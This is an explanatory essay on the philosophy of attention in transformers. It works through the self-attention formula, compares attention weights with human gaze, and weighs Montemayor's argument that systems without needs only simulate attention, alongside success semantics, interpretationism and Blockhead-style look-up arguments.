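*Self-attention* is the part of each layer that brings information from other tokens into a token's vector. It begins by multiplying the token's current vector x by three tables of numbers, or *matrices*, which training has set:

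q = xW_Q,  k = xW_K,  v = xW_V.

Engineers call q the token's *query*, k its *key* and v its *value*. All three are lists of numbers, but as a memory aid, engineers often describe the query as a question the token asks, the key as what another token offers in answer, and the value as the information that other token then passes on.

The network compares one token's query with another's key by multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. The sum is a score, and it is high when the two lists match well. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, who introduced the transformer in 2017 in *Attention Is All You Need*, wrote the whole step as

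Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

Q, K and V contain the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, one per row, and QKᵀ contains all the scores. The number d is the length of a query or key. Longer lists tend to give larger scores, and dividing by √d corrects for this and makes training more stable. The function *softmax* turns a token's scores s₁, s₂, … into positive weights that add up to 1:

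wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + …).

For example, take the words "the river bank" and suppose that the network is revising the vector for "bank". To keep the numbers small, let d be 4 and let the query for "bank" be (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys are (1, 0, 1, 0) for "river", (1, 0, 0, 0) for "bank" itself and (0, 1, 0, 1) for "the". The scores are then 4, 2 and 0, and dividing them by √4 gives 2, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. So the weights are

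- 0.67 for "river",
- 0.24 for "bank",
- 0.09 for "the".

The network multiplies each token's value by its weight and adds the results. If one entry of the values relates to water, and is 10 for "river" and 0 for the other two words, the sum for that entry is about 6.7. The network uses such sums to revise the vector for "bank". Entries in real networks seldom have such a clear meaning.

GPT-3 carries out this calculation 96 times in parallel in every layer, with different matrices each time. Each of these calculations is a *head*. One head might relate verbs to their subjects while another relates a word to its earlier occurrences. The network joins the heads' results and multiplies them by one more matrix. With 96 layers, GPT-3 has 9,216 heads.

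### Comparing the two

In *From Cognition to Computation*, Zhao, Xu and Gao (2024) see a real similarity in how people and transformers select information. The attention weights add up to 1, so if "river" gets more weight, the other words must get less, much as a listener who follows one conversation loses track of the rest.

Suppression is a less exact match. Softmax never gives a weight of zero, and in the example even "the" contributes 9 per cent. (A fixed rule does keep GPT-3 from using later tokens at all, but it applies regardless of their content.) This difference is easy to overstate. If one token's scaled score is 10 below another's, its weight is about 22,000 times smaller, and Treisman's filter doesn't block the ignored voice completely either. A more important difference is that a token with a low weight in one head may get nearly all the weight in another head in the same layer,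 whereas when you dismiss the man with the red suitcase, you stop dealing with him, at least for the moment.

Transformers also lack the human bottleneck, because they process all parts of a text in parallel. Zhao and colleagues conclude that self-attention serves to relate words to their context, not to cope with a shortage of capacity. The amount of computation still grows quickly with the length of the text. A head that compares every token with itself and all earlier ones makes about 2.1 million comparisons for 2,048 tokens, and roughly a hundred times as many for a text ten times as long. Engineers can handle this growth by adding computers, but nobody can expand a driver's attention in the same way.

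Watzl argues in *Earthworms, Google servers, and an important kind of freedom* that a mind with access to all of Google's servers would need attention more than we do, because information is useless unless it is organised. If he is right, the lack of a bottleneck in transformers is no reason to deny that they attend. He also thinks it is useful that only a few things can have top priority at once, because nothing has priority if everything does. This condition is harder for a transformer to meet, since one head may put most of its weight on "river" and another on "the" before the network mixes the results. The formula for self-attention ranks tokens within a head but not across the whole model. A trained network might still develop an overall ranking across its layers, but researchers would have to find that out by experiment.

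Zhao and colleagues also contrast the two kinds of control over human attention with a transformer's attention weights, which they describe as entirely driven by data. That needs some qualification, because training sets the matrices, but the network computes the weights afresh for every text, and the text can include instructions. If a prompt begins by asking for every colour mentioned in a story, the request can affect the queries of all the tokens that follow. Psychologists direct their participants' attention in a similar way, by telling them what to look for. But participants also have interests of their own, which may distract them from the task. Nothing in the attention formula corresponds to such interests, although the formula doesn't rule out a trained network having something similar.

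These comparisons all concern one component, but for Wu attention is something a subject does, so they may be made at the wrong level. An AI system repairing a program might open one of forty files because an error message mentions it, then edit the faulty line. The system as a whole has then selected a target to guide its response. If the system is an agent, this comes close to satisfying Wu's definition, and it would do so even if engineers had built the network without self-attention. A transformer that only sorts email, by contrast, uses self-attention all the time, but few people would conclude that it attends to the email. Montemayor's argument depends on whether the repairing system is an agent in the required sense, with needs that its selections serve.

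### Disagreement over the name

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues who gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and then took the names as evidence of what the programs did. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". Melanie Mitchell's *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021) revived the phrase, listing such names among the fallacies that make researchers overconfident. Montemayor applies her warning to transformers. He grants that their designers took some inspiration from human attention and calls this a step in the right direction, but he thinks that the result only simulates attention routines and that engineers should not yet call it "attention".

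The warning is against inferring from the name "attention" that transformers attend, and one can accept it without deciding whether they do. Computer memory also has a psychological name, but few people think that their laptop recalls past experiences.

Others think the name is accurate. Tait, Bensemann and Wang (2024), in *Is GPT-4 conscious?*, count attention among nine requirements for consciousness and conclude that GPT-4 meets it "as ably as humans do". In their view, a system only needs a way to discriminate information in its environment, so that it can attend to part of it and process that part further. This definition either uses the word "attend" to define attention or requires only selection. They add that GPT-3's 96 heads let it attend to 96 parts of its environment at once, whereas people manage two to four. But GPT-3 has 96 heads in each layer, and each spreads its weight over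 many tokens, so the number of heads isn't the number of things it attends to.

In *Frontiers of Self-Attention and Artificial Consciousness* (2026), Normandale, Afsharnia and colleagues cite new evidence that the largest language models can monitor their own attention and adjust it during a task. People do something similar when they notice that their mind has wandered and bring it back. If this evidence holds up, these models have a form of control that the softmax formula doesn't provide by itself. Normandale and colleagues recognise that a model might produce sentences about its attention only because it has learned from human writing, so they propose to look inside the network for a variable that tracks its attention and to disturb that variable. If the model's priorities and its reports about them both changed as predicted, the reports would be more than imitation.

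### Comparisons with human gaze

Several groups have measured how closely attention weights match where people look. In reading studies, they record how long people's eyes rest on each word, give the same sentences to a transformer, and add up the attention weight each word receives. They then calculate the correlation between viewing time and attention weight.

*Eye Gaze and Self-attention*, a 2022 study led by Joshua Bensemann, compared several collections of eye-tracking data with transformers such as BERT, a 2018 network that learned to fill in missing words. The time people spent on a word correlated strongly with the attention weights in the early layers. Larger networks didn't match people better than smaller ones, so the team suspected that the match comes from the transformer architecture.

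In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, published the same year, Oliver Eberle and colleagues asked whether the match depends on what people are reading for. Their readers either judged the sentiment of a sentence or looked for a particular relation in it, such as who had won which award. The team used an established psychological model of eye movements in reading for comparison. The attention weights of large pre-trained networks predicted where people looked, but training the networks further on the readers' own task didn't increase the correlation. This is evidence against a close likeness to human attention in the respect that matters most to Montemayor, which is that human attention serves a task.

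Vision transformers apply self-attention to patches of an image instead of words. In *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (2025), Takuto Yamamoto, Hirosato Akahoshi and Shigeru Kitazawa compared this attention with the gaze of people watching videos. Networks trained on labelled images tended to spread their attention weights widely. Other networks were trained without labels to produce matching outputs for different crops of the same picture, and the attention heads in their later layers fell into three groups. About 20 per cent of these heads concentrated on key points such as the main character's eyes, and their attention resembled human gaze. About 60 per cent covered whole figures, and the remaining 20 per cent covered the background.

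Both kinds of network used the same formula, so the formula alone doesn't produce human-like patterns, at least in vision. Even so, these patterns appeared in networks that nobody had trained to imitate gaze, perhaps because faces and figures are informative parts of a scene for any system that has to recognise it again.

Word length and rarity could also produce a correlation like this. People look longer at long and rare words, and a network may give such words more weight for unrelated reasons. The match in reading is strongest in the early layers, which is consistent with this explanation because a word's vector there still depends mostly on the word itself. Gaze is also only a rough guide to human attention, since Posner's participants shifted their attention while keeping their eyes still. So a high correlation is good evidence that people and networks give more weight to the same words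 or places, but much weaker evidence that they do so for the same reason.

### Whether attention weights explain outputs

The comparisons with gaze also assume that the words with high weights are the ones that influenced the network's answer. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace challenged this in *Attention is not Explanation* (2019). They studied networks of an older design, which read a text word by word and had a single attention step before the answer. The weights often disagreed with other measures of which words had influenced the answer. When they replaced the weights with very different ones and left the rest of the network unchanged, the answer often stayed almost the same. For example, one network still classified a hostile film review as negative when its weights favoured different words.

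Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that this wasn't a fair test. Training adjusts the attention weights together with the rest of the network, so a real alternative would be a whole network trained to give the same answers with different attention weights. They trained such networks, but the alternative weights were less helpful than the original ones when used to guide a simpler model. They also found that for some of the tasks a network did about as well with equal weights on every word, so the weights could hardly have explained much in those cases. They added that an explanation can be useful without being the only possible one.

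Both sides have a point, and the weights are even harder to interpret in a transformer. In the example above, "river" had a weight of 0.67, but it would have contributed almost nothing if the numbers in its value had been close to zero. By the fiftieth layer, the vector at the position of "river" also contains information from the words before it, so a weight on that position isn't only a weight on that word.

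A more reliable method is to change something inside the network and see how the output changes. If a researcher blocks the flow of information from "river" to "bank" and the network starts to write about loans, the connection mattered in that sentence, whether or not human readers looked at "river".

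## The argument that a system without needs only simulates attention

Montemayor would deny that a transformer attends to words even if experiments showed that it gives most weight to the same words as a human reader and that those words drive its answers. His objection concerns whose needs the selection serves, so it applies however closely the transformer matches the reader.

### The argument in steps

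Montemayor develops the argument over several chapters of *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*. Put in order, it runs:

1. To attend is to select what is relevant to one's own needs, out of motives of one's own, and to suppress the rest.
2. Current AI systems have no needs of their own. They work on problems that people set, for the sake of people's needs.
3. So current AI systems do not attend.
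4. A system that matches the results of human attention without attending is only extensionally equivalent to an attentive human.
5. So a current AI system that matched those results perfectly would still be only extensionally equivalent.

The reasoning is valid, and line 4 only defines a term. Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to reject line 1 or line 2.

The terminology comes from logic. The formulas 2(x + 3) and 2x + 6 give the same number for every x, so they are *extensionally* equivalent, but the steps for calculating it differ. *Intensional* (with an s, and unrelated to intentionality) refers to how the result is reached. Montemayor calls a system extensionally equivalent if it is at least as reliable and accurate as people but lacks the agency that connects motives with needs. An intensionally equivalent system would get its results by attending, because it was motivated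 to satisfy cognitive needs of its own. It wouldn't have to be made of the same material as a brain. He thinks current systems are extensionally equivalent at best, since they don't yet match people in every respect.

Montemayor uses *cognitive needs* to mean the conditions an agent must meet, and the problems it must solve, to maintain its well-being. The most basic are *representational needs*. An agent has to represent its surroundings accurately enough to act successfully, for example to find food or shelter. He adds biological and emotional needs, and a rational need to give other agents consistent reasons for one's actions. An agent ranks these needs, and its attention follows the ranking.

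He takes the link between needs and minds from the French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, who wrote in the 1740s that "beings that have no needs have no minds". La Mettrie thought that plants have no needs. Plants do need water, but he seems to have meant that they don't have to look for anything, because the earth feeds them where they stand. An animal has to find its food, so it must be able to tell food from everything else.

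Montemayor takes an example from Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who asked Google when the first bridge was ever built. The top result was about the first iron bridge, from 1779. Montemayor comments that the search engine could not work out the accuracy conditions of "first bridge ever built", and that a correct answer would have been an accident. This is hard to say of a current language model, which will usually explain that people built bridges long before anyone recorded them, and which answers many similar questions correctly. If the objection is to apply to such a model, "accident" has to mean more than unreliability. Montemayor also says that he can trust his fridge to work, but that this is nothing like trusting a friend, who succeeds through abilities that she controls and is responsible for. His objection to a reliable language model would have to be that, like the fridge, it does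 not succeed through abilities of that kind.

### Attention without consciousness

Montemayor's standard doesn't exclude machines from the start, because he thinks an agent can attend without *phenomenal consciousness*, which is what it is like to feel a pain or see a colour. His examples include the driver's unnoticed glances at the mirror and judgements about grammar. English speakers can tell at once that "She gave to him it" is wrong, although few could state the rule. They are exercising an ability they control, which Montemayor thinks is enough to make the judgement rational, whatever it feels like.

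An experiment also suggests that a person can attend to a place without being aware of seeing anything there. Robert Kentridge and his colleagues studied a man known as GY, who had damage to his visual cortex and reported seeing nothing in part of his visual field. He responded faster to targets in that area when a cue had correctly indicated where they would appear. Some philosophers reply that he attended to the place and not to the target. Jesse Prinz holds that a perceptual state becomes conscious when we attend to it. If he is right, a machine that attended the way we do might well be conscious too.

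Montemayor doubts that any machine could be conscious, because he thinks consciousness is rooted in biology. He believes that caring about others depends on bodily feelings, so a machine that could pay attention could fully equal humans in reasoning and knowledge but be only extensionally equivalent to them in morality. It might classify people's emotions very well without sharing them, as psychopaths do.

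It isn't clear that Montemayor can separate needs from feelings as sharply as he does. If a need is something that matters to an agent's well-being, it's hard to see what could be good or bad for a machine that feels nothing. He discusses a related argument by Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science. If having a mind requires being alive, and being alive requires a metabolism, then no computer has a mind, because computers can only simulate a metabolism. Montemayor replies that life may be necessary for consciousness but not for intelligence, since a machine could in principle satisfy representational and rational needs. But he defines representational needs as needs an agent has because it has other needs to satisfy, so the machine would need something else too.

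Montemayor suggests that a machine's need for maintenance could play the part that biological needs play in animals. A robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when the battery runs low already has something like this, and few people would say that it attends to the charger. Montemayor could answer that the vacuum cleaner has a single need and a fixed response, whereas an agent weighs many needs against each other. That seems sensible, but it means that the number and organisation of a system's needs matter, not just whether it has any.

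### Must attention serve one's own needs?

Wu defines attention as selection that guides a subject's response, without mentioning needs. It also isn't obvious that people always attend to what serves their own needs. Colin Cherry's participants repeated the voice in one ear because he had asked them to, and they had no need to hear what it said. Montemayor could reply that they wanted to help or to be paid. But Cherry's instruction, not a wish for money, explains why they selected one voice over the other.

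A proofreader, for example, may work to pay her rent. The rent explains why she is at her desk, but the manuscript and the rules of punctuation explain why she looks at a particular comma. If she learned halfway down the page that she had won the lottery, and finished the page out of habit, she would still be attending to it.

There is still good reason to connect attention with needs. Information can only be relevant to something, and an agent's needs help explain what that is. Montemayor also stresses that attention includes knowing when to start a search, when to end it and which problems are worth the effort. If the proofreader smells smoke, she will drop the manuscript, while a proofreading program will go on correcting commas during a fire. This important difference shows that human attention does more than select things within a task, but such selection may still be attention.

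A weaker premise would be easier to defend. We could say that attention is selection guided by goals, in an agent that has several goals and can change its priorities when they conflict. That would exclude spam filters and light receptors in the eye without requiring anything to be good or bad for the agent. Whether a particular AI system attends would then depend on how it behaves and how it works.

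### Do trained goals count as needs?

Montemayor says that current systems aren't autonomous partly because "we give them the problems they must solve". But where a goal came from can't settle whose it is. Evolution gave people their hunger, and parents often shape their children's ambitions. A woman who became a doctor because her father insisted may now care about medicine as much as anyone. If a machine's goals are not its own, that must be because of how they work in the machine.

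The aim of a language model's training is a poor candidate for a need. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum essay from 2024, describes modelling text as a language model's goal in the way that reproduction is a human's goal. But many people have no wish to reproduce. Natural selection favoured their ancestors for having children, but left these people with other desires, such as for food and company. Similarly, training that rewards good predictions needn't produce a network that wants to predict.

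Reinforcement learning is a better candidate. The system tries things out, and the training procedure makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. The reward is only a number, and a language model normally stops receiving it when training ends, so the finished system doesn't need it as an animal needs food. But the training may produce a system that pursues goals. A network trained only to label photographs improves each answer separately, whereas a system trained on rewards can learn to do something now because of what it makes possible later, such as sacrificing a pawn to open a line of attack. In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, the philosopher Patrick Butlin argues that such systems meet plausible conditions for a minimal form of agency. He adds that systems that use a model of their environment to compare possible courses of action may even act for reasons.

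If Butlin is right, some machines are already agents, but it doesn't follow that they have needs. A chess program plays to win, but it is hard to see how losing could be bad for it. So someone who defines needs by well-being won't accept that a machine has needs just because it pursues goals, however skilfully.

Montemayor calls the rewards used in AI "unemotional simulacra of the biological version". This objection doesn't fit well with the rest of his view. He also argues that an unemotional machine could be a fully competent thinker, and might even have an advantage because feelings wouldn't distract it. He then says that current AI lacks a framework for inference, a sense of what is salient, and attention routines nested inside one another. Those are claims about how a system is organised, and researchers can test them without deciding whether it has any well-being.

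### Agents that work on long tasks

GPT-3 only continued text, whereas systems such as GPT-6 Astra can carry out long software tasks. Suppose a company asks such an agent to move its booking system to a new database. The company sets only the overall task, so the agent has to work out for itself what might go wrong and which of several hundred files matter. It may also have to put one fault aside because another is blocking the work, and remember to come back to it.

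This weakens one of Montemayor's contrasts. He says that current systems optimise solutions to problems they are given, while genuine agents also recognise which problems are important. But doing this is a good part of an AI agent's work on a long task. The AI agent's selections also look quite like an attention routine, since they serve near-term aims within a longer plan.

The company still sets the overall task, and once that task is done the agent has nothing else to do. An employee who did the same work would go home and think about dinner. A longer task doesn't give the agent anything like that, but it does mean that the company's instruction explains much less of what the agent selects. So if attention requires needs at the top of the hierarchy, long-running agents still only simulate it. But if Taylor is right that we should compare machines with people feature by feature, these agents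 are much more like us than GPT-3 was, and their lack of needs is just one of the remaining differences.

Developers may have good reason to keep AI systems free of needs. Montemayor points out that a system with needs of its own would not reliably put ours first, and that a completely obedient system would not be intelligent by his definition. He regards this as a dilemma for anyone who wants AI to be both intelligent and beneficial. Someone who only wants useful work done could accept the obedient system and concede that it isn't intelligent in Montemayor's sense.

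### Success semantics

Montemayor takes the structure of his account from the philosopher Frank Ramsey. In this structure, an agent has motives and acts on them, and the action succeeds if certain conditions hold. Ramsey used it to explain what beliefs are about, and it is the basis of success semantics.

In *Facts and Propositions* (1927), Ramsey describes a chicken that won't eat a certain sort of caterpillar because of unpleasant experiences with them. Avoiding the caterpillars saves the chicken from illness if they are poisonous but makes it miss a meal if they aren't, so avoiding them is useful if and only if they are poisonous. Ramsey suggests that this makes the chicken's behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, and that the belief is true if they are.

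The proposal offers an answer to the disjunction problem. Suppose the poisonous caterpillars have orange stripes, a harmless species has evolved the same stripes, and the chicken now avoids both. The chicken gains nothing by avoiding the harmless ones, so they aren't part of what its representation is about, and it makes a mistake when it avoids one.

People have many desires, and the same belief can lead to different actions. If the woman who believes there is milk in her fridge wants tea, she may go to the kitchen. If she wants to save money, she may walk past the shop. J. T. Whyte's *Success Semantics* (1990) allows for this. His definition is roughly that

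a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that any action it would cause, in combination with a desire, fulfils that desire.

One objection is that this explains the content of beliefs by assuming the content of desires, since we can't say whether an action succeeded until we know what the agent wanted. Whyte later proposed that a desire is for whatever normally makes it go away and reinforces the behaviour that brought this about. But a pill can make hunger go away, so the proposal depends heavily on what counts as normal. And if a man wants his grandchildren to be happy after his death, he won't be alive for their happiness to make his desire go away or reinforce his behaviour.

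Appealing to needs avoids this circularity. A chicken needs food and needs to avoid poison, whether or not any state in its brain is about either. Its needs can therefore determine what counts as success before we have explained the content of any desire. This is probably the best reason for thinking that needs matter to representation as well as to attention, and it may be why Montemayor sometimes denies that current systems have real representations.

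A false belief can also lead to success by luck. The woman may be wrong that there is milk in the fridge, but find a new carton on the counter on her way there. Whyte's definition can handle this case, because she won't be lucky in every action that the belief might cause. Failure with a true belief is harder to explain. If there is milk in the fridge but the door is stuck, her belief is true and she still fails. It would be absurd to add the state of the door to what she believes about the milk. A defender can say that she also assumes the door will open, and that only her beliefs taken together guarantee success. The defender then has to explain which part of the guarantee belongs to which belief.

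### Does a lack of needs remove content?

Even if success semantics is correct, a system without needs could represent things as long as its actions can succeed or fail. Suppose the agent working on the booking system edits line 40 of a program because it is in a state that we would describe as believing the fault is there. The edit will fix the program only if the fault is in line 40. The task provides the standard of success, even though the company set it. Similarly, if a manager asks an employee to go to the stockroom and she goes upstairs, she has a belief about where the stockroom is, and that belief has a truth condition no matter who wanted her to go.

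The company can give the agent a goal, but it is hard to see how it could give the agent a belief about line 40, since nobody at the company has thought about that line and perhaps nobody knows it exists. This counts against the objection that the agent's intentionality is only derived, meaning that its states get their content from the company when it assigns the goal.

Other theories of representation rely even less on needs. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026), Goldstein and Levinstein test language models against conditions drawn from the theories of information, structure and function. They add two from Jerry Fodor: inner states must cause what the system does, and must do so in ways that resemble ordinary reasoning. A system could meet all these conditions without needing anything. Goldstein and Levinstein treat desires and intentions as a separate question, which depends on whether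 the system has robust dispositions to act, so their argument that language models represent the world doesn't depend on the models having desires or intentions. The lack of needs counts against content only if needs are the sole source of success, and the example of the assigned task suggests they aren't.

### Judging by behaviour

Montemayor thinks that two agents can behave identically but have different motives and attend to different things. *Interpretationists*, by contrast, think that a system has beliefs and desires if it behaves in sufficiently complex ways that beliefs and desires best explain.

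Daniel Dennett's version starts from how we predict things. We can predict what an alarm clock will do from its physics or, more easily, from what its maker designed it to do. We can predict a chess computer's moves even more easily by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, and asking what it ought to do next. Dennett called this the *intentional stance* and held that anything whose behaviour we can predict reliably and extensively this way really does have beliefs. He wrote that Martians clever enough to reach Earth would have beliefs and desires "no matter what their internal structure".

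*The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition* applies the intentional stance to language models and argues that no other stance explains their behaviour as well. One commenter pointed out that you can say a thermostat wants the room warm without expecting it to make long-term plans, so saying that a chatbot has beliefs tells us little until we know what else we should expect of it. Another thought the essay made Dennett too much of a behaviourist, since he expected a full explanation of belief to refer to inner states. A third mentioned the "shocking gaps" in what language models understand, where predictions based on the intentional stance fail, though this objection weakens as such failures become rarer.

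Donald Davidson also connected having beliefs with being open to interpretation, but he asked for more than matching behaviour. His interpreter works out what a speaker means and what she believes at the same time, by noticing what in their shared surroundings prompts her words and by assuming that she is mostly right. The interpreter couldn't do this from a transcript alone. Davidson also thought that meaning depends on a speaker's history, so he denied that the Swampman, which would behave exactly as he did, could mean anything by its words.

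If having beliefs and desires is just a matter of behaving the right way, a complete match in behaviour leaves nothing for intensional equivalence to add, except perhaps needs understood as a matter of well-being. A machine would have motives of its own if they best explained what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein think that for language models this depends on whether their outputs are stable enough to be best explained as promoting goals. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive but not decisive. GPT-3 would praise science when writing as Sarah and criticise it when writing as Bob, which counts against its having stable goals of its own. An agent that keeps to one aim through days' worth of work is a better candidate for having such goals.

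Grzankowski (2024), in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, argues that behaviour is much weaker evidence of intelligence in language models than in the cases we are used to. He recalls Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was responding to cues that people gave unintentionally. When a child solves a puzzle, or a crow bends a straw to fish food out of a bottle, we have other reasons to credit them with intelligence, because their brains resemble ours and we share an evolutionary history with them. We have no such background knowledge about language models, and their training on huge amounts of human writing makes mimicry a more serious possibility.

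Grzankowski recommends finding out what language models' inner states represent and what procedures the models carry out, without concluding that they lack intelligence. This is good advice for Montemayor's question too, though a researcher testing his claim would look for something different inside the network, such as a lasting order of priorities that the system brings to every task.

### The argument from jumbled images

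Montemayor also draws on machines' strange mistakes. Janelle Shane, who writes about the oddities of AI, trained an image generator on the television programme *The Great British Bake Off* and pictures of squirrels. It produced fragments of bodies, bread and hair, and eyes without faces. Montemayor says you can trick people and animals into misperceiving things, but never into "this kind of completely jumbled chaos". He thinks no agent with a real need to represent its surroundings would produce such images.

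Some evidence supports the idea that attention prevents jumbles. Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt briefly showed coloured letters to people who were busy with another task. The participants often combined the colour of one letter with the shape of another, and reported a red X, for example, when the X was green and a different letter was red. Treisman proposed that attention joins an object's features together. So human perception can also become jumbled, on a small scale, when attention is elsewhere.

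But Shane's network was making pictures, so it is fairer to compare it with people drawing than with people looking at a scene. The psychologist Rebecca Lawson found that many people can't draw a bicycle that would work. Some draw the chain around both wheels, which would make the bicycle impossible to steer. People make these mistakes even though they have needs and have seen bicycles all their lives.

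Image generators have also improved so much that they can now produce a convincing picture of a baking tent, with whole cakes and the bakers' eyes in the right place. Developers achieved this with more data, larger networks and better training methods, without giving the networks needs. A lack of needs therefore can't be what made Shane's images so jumbled.

Montemayor could accept this without giving up his main argument, since an extensionally equivalent system may be more accurate than people. Mistakes can sometimes reveal a lack of understanding even when success wouldn't prove understanding. Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, failed when his questioner didn't know the answer. That test worked because a horse that could do arithmetic wouldn't have needed the questioner to know. Shane's images would be a similar test only if a system without needs couldn't draw a face properly,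 and current image generators can.

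## Whether learning from data can yield more than matching behaviour

Montemayor also objects to the way current systems learn. In *The Prospect of a Humanitarian Artificial Intelligence*, he writes that AI may match our attention routines "by sheer data-driven strategic learning" without coming close to accurately representing its surroundings. He says that children and animals generalise from very little. Others similarly complain that a language model has merely learned from data.

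A woman who picked up French by living in Lyon learned it from data, and nobody thinks less of her French for that. To say that a system "merely" learned from data adds a claim about the result, that the system has only stored old examples or found a way to imitate them. This may be true of some systems, but it doesn't follow from how they learned. Millière and Buckner call a similar inference the *redescription fallacy*. One example is the argument that a model trained to predict tokens does nothing else, and so cannot reason. Someone who argues this way mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the model does.

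### Turing on rewards and punishments

Montemayor finds support in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), where the mathematician Alan Turing suggested building a machine like a child's mind and then educating it. Reward signals would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishment signals would make it less likely. But Turing warned that if the teacher had no other way to communicate, the amount of information reaching the pupil could not exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who learned the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would be hit many times before getting it right.

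Turing imagined a child learning a poem through yes-or-no questions, with a blow for every "no". Each answer carries at most one *bit* of information, so n answers can pick out one possibility from 2ⁿ. The poem begins "The boy stood on the burning deck". If the child has to find each of these seven words among about a thousand, each word takes ten questions, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. The line therefore takes seventy questions, and about half of the answers would be blows. Turing concluded that the teacher also needs "unemotional" channels, such as a language for giving orders. Montemayor thinks that machine learning depends, roughly speaking, on the kind of training Turing criticised, and infers that it "cannot really be learning".

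GPT-3's main training gave it much more than a yes or no, because it supplied the actual next token each time, out of a vocabulary of 50,257. Picking one token from that many takes at most

log₂ 50,257 ≈ 15.6 bits.

Over 300 billion tokens, this comes to about 4.7 trillion bits. If the network had instead attempted a million tasks and received only a yes or no for each, the limit would have been a million bits.

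The larger figure is only an upper limit. Most text is partly predictable, and a token to which the network already gave a probability of 0.9 carries only about 0.15 bits. A high total also doesn't mean that there was much to learn. A text of 300 billion tokens chosen uniformly at random would reach the limit exactly, but studying it would not help predict the next token. So the calculation resolves Turing's worry about the amount of information, but it doesn't show what GPT-3 learned from it.

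Turing's remark applies better to reinforcement learning. If a system works on a program for an hour and is then told only whether it passed or failed, it gets at most one bit of feedback. But reinforcement learning usually comes after training on text, and developers use rewards partly to make the network follow instructions in ordinary language. This is close to what Turing recommended, since he thought rewards and punishments could teach a machine to obey orders given in a language if an "unemotional" channel of communication was also available.

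Turing also only partly supports Montemayor's view that a child machine needs a built-in framework for inference. He mentioned a built-in system of logic as one option, but he hoped that the child's brain had "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets".

### A machine that looks up its answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine, now known as Blockhead, that only reproduces what people have put into it. Programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, giving the machine's side the replies that Block's aunt Bertha might have made. The machine finds the conversation so far in its list and prints the next reply. Anyone typing to it would think they were talking to an intelligent person, but the programmers did all the thinking. Block concluded that intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour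 itself.

GPT-3 cannot be a Blockhead, a program that stores a response to every possible input. There are 50,257²⁰, or about 10⁹⁴, possible prompts of 20 tokens, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Most of these prompts are gibberish, but even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, more than 500 million for each of GPT-3's 175 billion parameters.

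This rules out a complete table, but a model could still store many passages and use them when it can. Language models memorise some of their training text word for word. John Morris and colleagues estimated in 2025 that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that holds for GPT-3, it can store about 2 bits per training token, whereas encoding a token without using its context takes 15.6 bits. GPT-3 could therefore store most of the text only by exploiting regularities in it, which goes beyond storing examples.

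Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, treats memorisation and look-up as the main rival to explanations that appeal to representation. On his account, an inner state represents some feature if

- it carries information about the feature, so that knowing the state reduces uncertainty about the feature;
- the system can exploit this information;
- exploiting it enables behaviour that copes with changes in the circumstances; and
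- the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour.

The first condition is much weaker than Dretske's, which required certainty. Yetman also leaves out the possibility of error, which is central to Montemayor's definition. One of Yetman's reasons is that a map of Toronto with the right highways but the wrong side streets can serve a driver who uses only highways. The map is still wrong about the side streets, so the example shows that a misrepresentation can be harmless, but not that a state could represent something without being able to get it wrong.

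A look-up table fails on anything its makers left out. For example, a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 does not include 13 × 12. Yetman therefore looks for cases in which models succeed on material unlike their training data, such as a network making legal moves in a board game from positions it was not trained on.

Another of his cases is a colour experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick. They gave a language model sixty examples that paired colour names with the numerical codes used for screens, all from one part of the spectrum, then asked it to name codes from another part. The right name was among its top three answers 34 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent when they had paired names and codes at random. Since the model might have seen real colour codes in its training text, they also rotated the whole range of colours, so that each name had a wrong code but similar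 colours still had similar codes. The model was still far from perfect, but it did just as well, at 36 per cent, even though memorised codes would have been no use.

A defender of look-up could reply that the table might match inputs approximately. Yetman imagines a translation program that compares words by their pairs of neighbouring letters. It has stored the French *chaton* for "kitten", so it also gives *chaton* for "kitty", a word it has never seen. He answers that such a program has to represent features of its input to compare them. That seems right on his definition, but it shows little, because the features are only pairs of letters. The same program would probably translate "kitchen" as *chaton* too.

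### Shallow rules

The translation program has gone beyond its stored examples without learning what makes a translation correct. Many sceptics now take a similar view of language models, which they think contain a vast collection of *shallow rules*. A rule is shallow if it relies on something that often accompanies the right answer but has little to do with why that answer is right.

Tom McCoy and colleagues tested whether BERT could tell if one sentence followed from another. BERT tended to classify the second sentence as following whenever it used only words from the first. For example, it would classify "the doctor paid the actor" as following from "the doctor was paid by the actor". This rule mostly gives the right answer in the usual tests, so BERT's high scores had hidden its reliance on the rule.

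Sceptics argue that language models do well on tasks that resemble their training examples and badly on those that don't. Millière and Buckner acknowledge evidence for this, since trivially rewording a problem can make a model's performance collapse. But people can also fail at tasks they understand when they are tired or misread the question, so a failure doesn't prove that the ability is missing.

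Success is equally hard to interpret. Yetman describes a driver called Maha, whose partner phones to ask her to collect the children from school. She has never driven there from where she is, but she gets there. Her arrival alone doesn't show whether she worked out the route from a map in her head or just turned right at every corner, which in her town happens to lead to the school.

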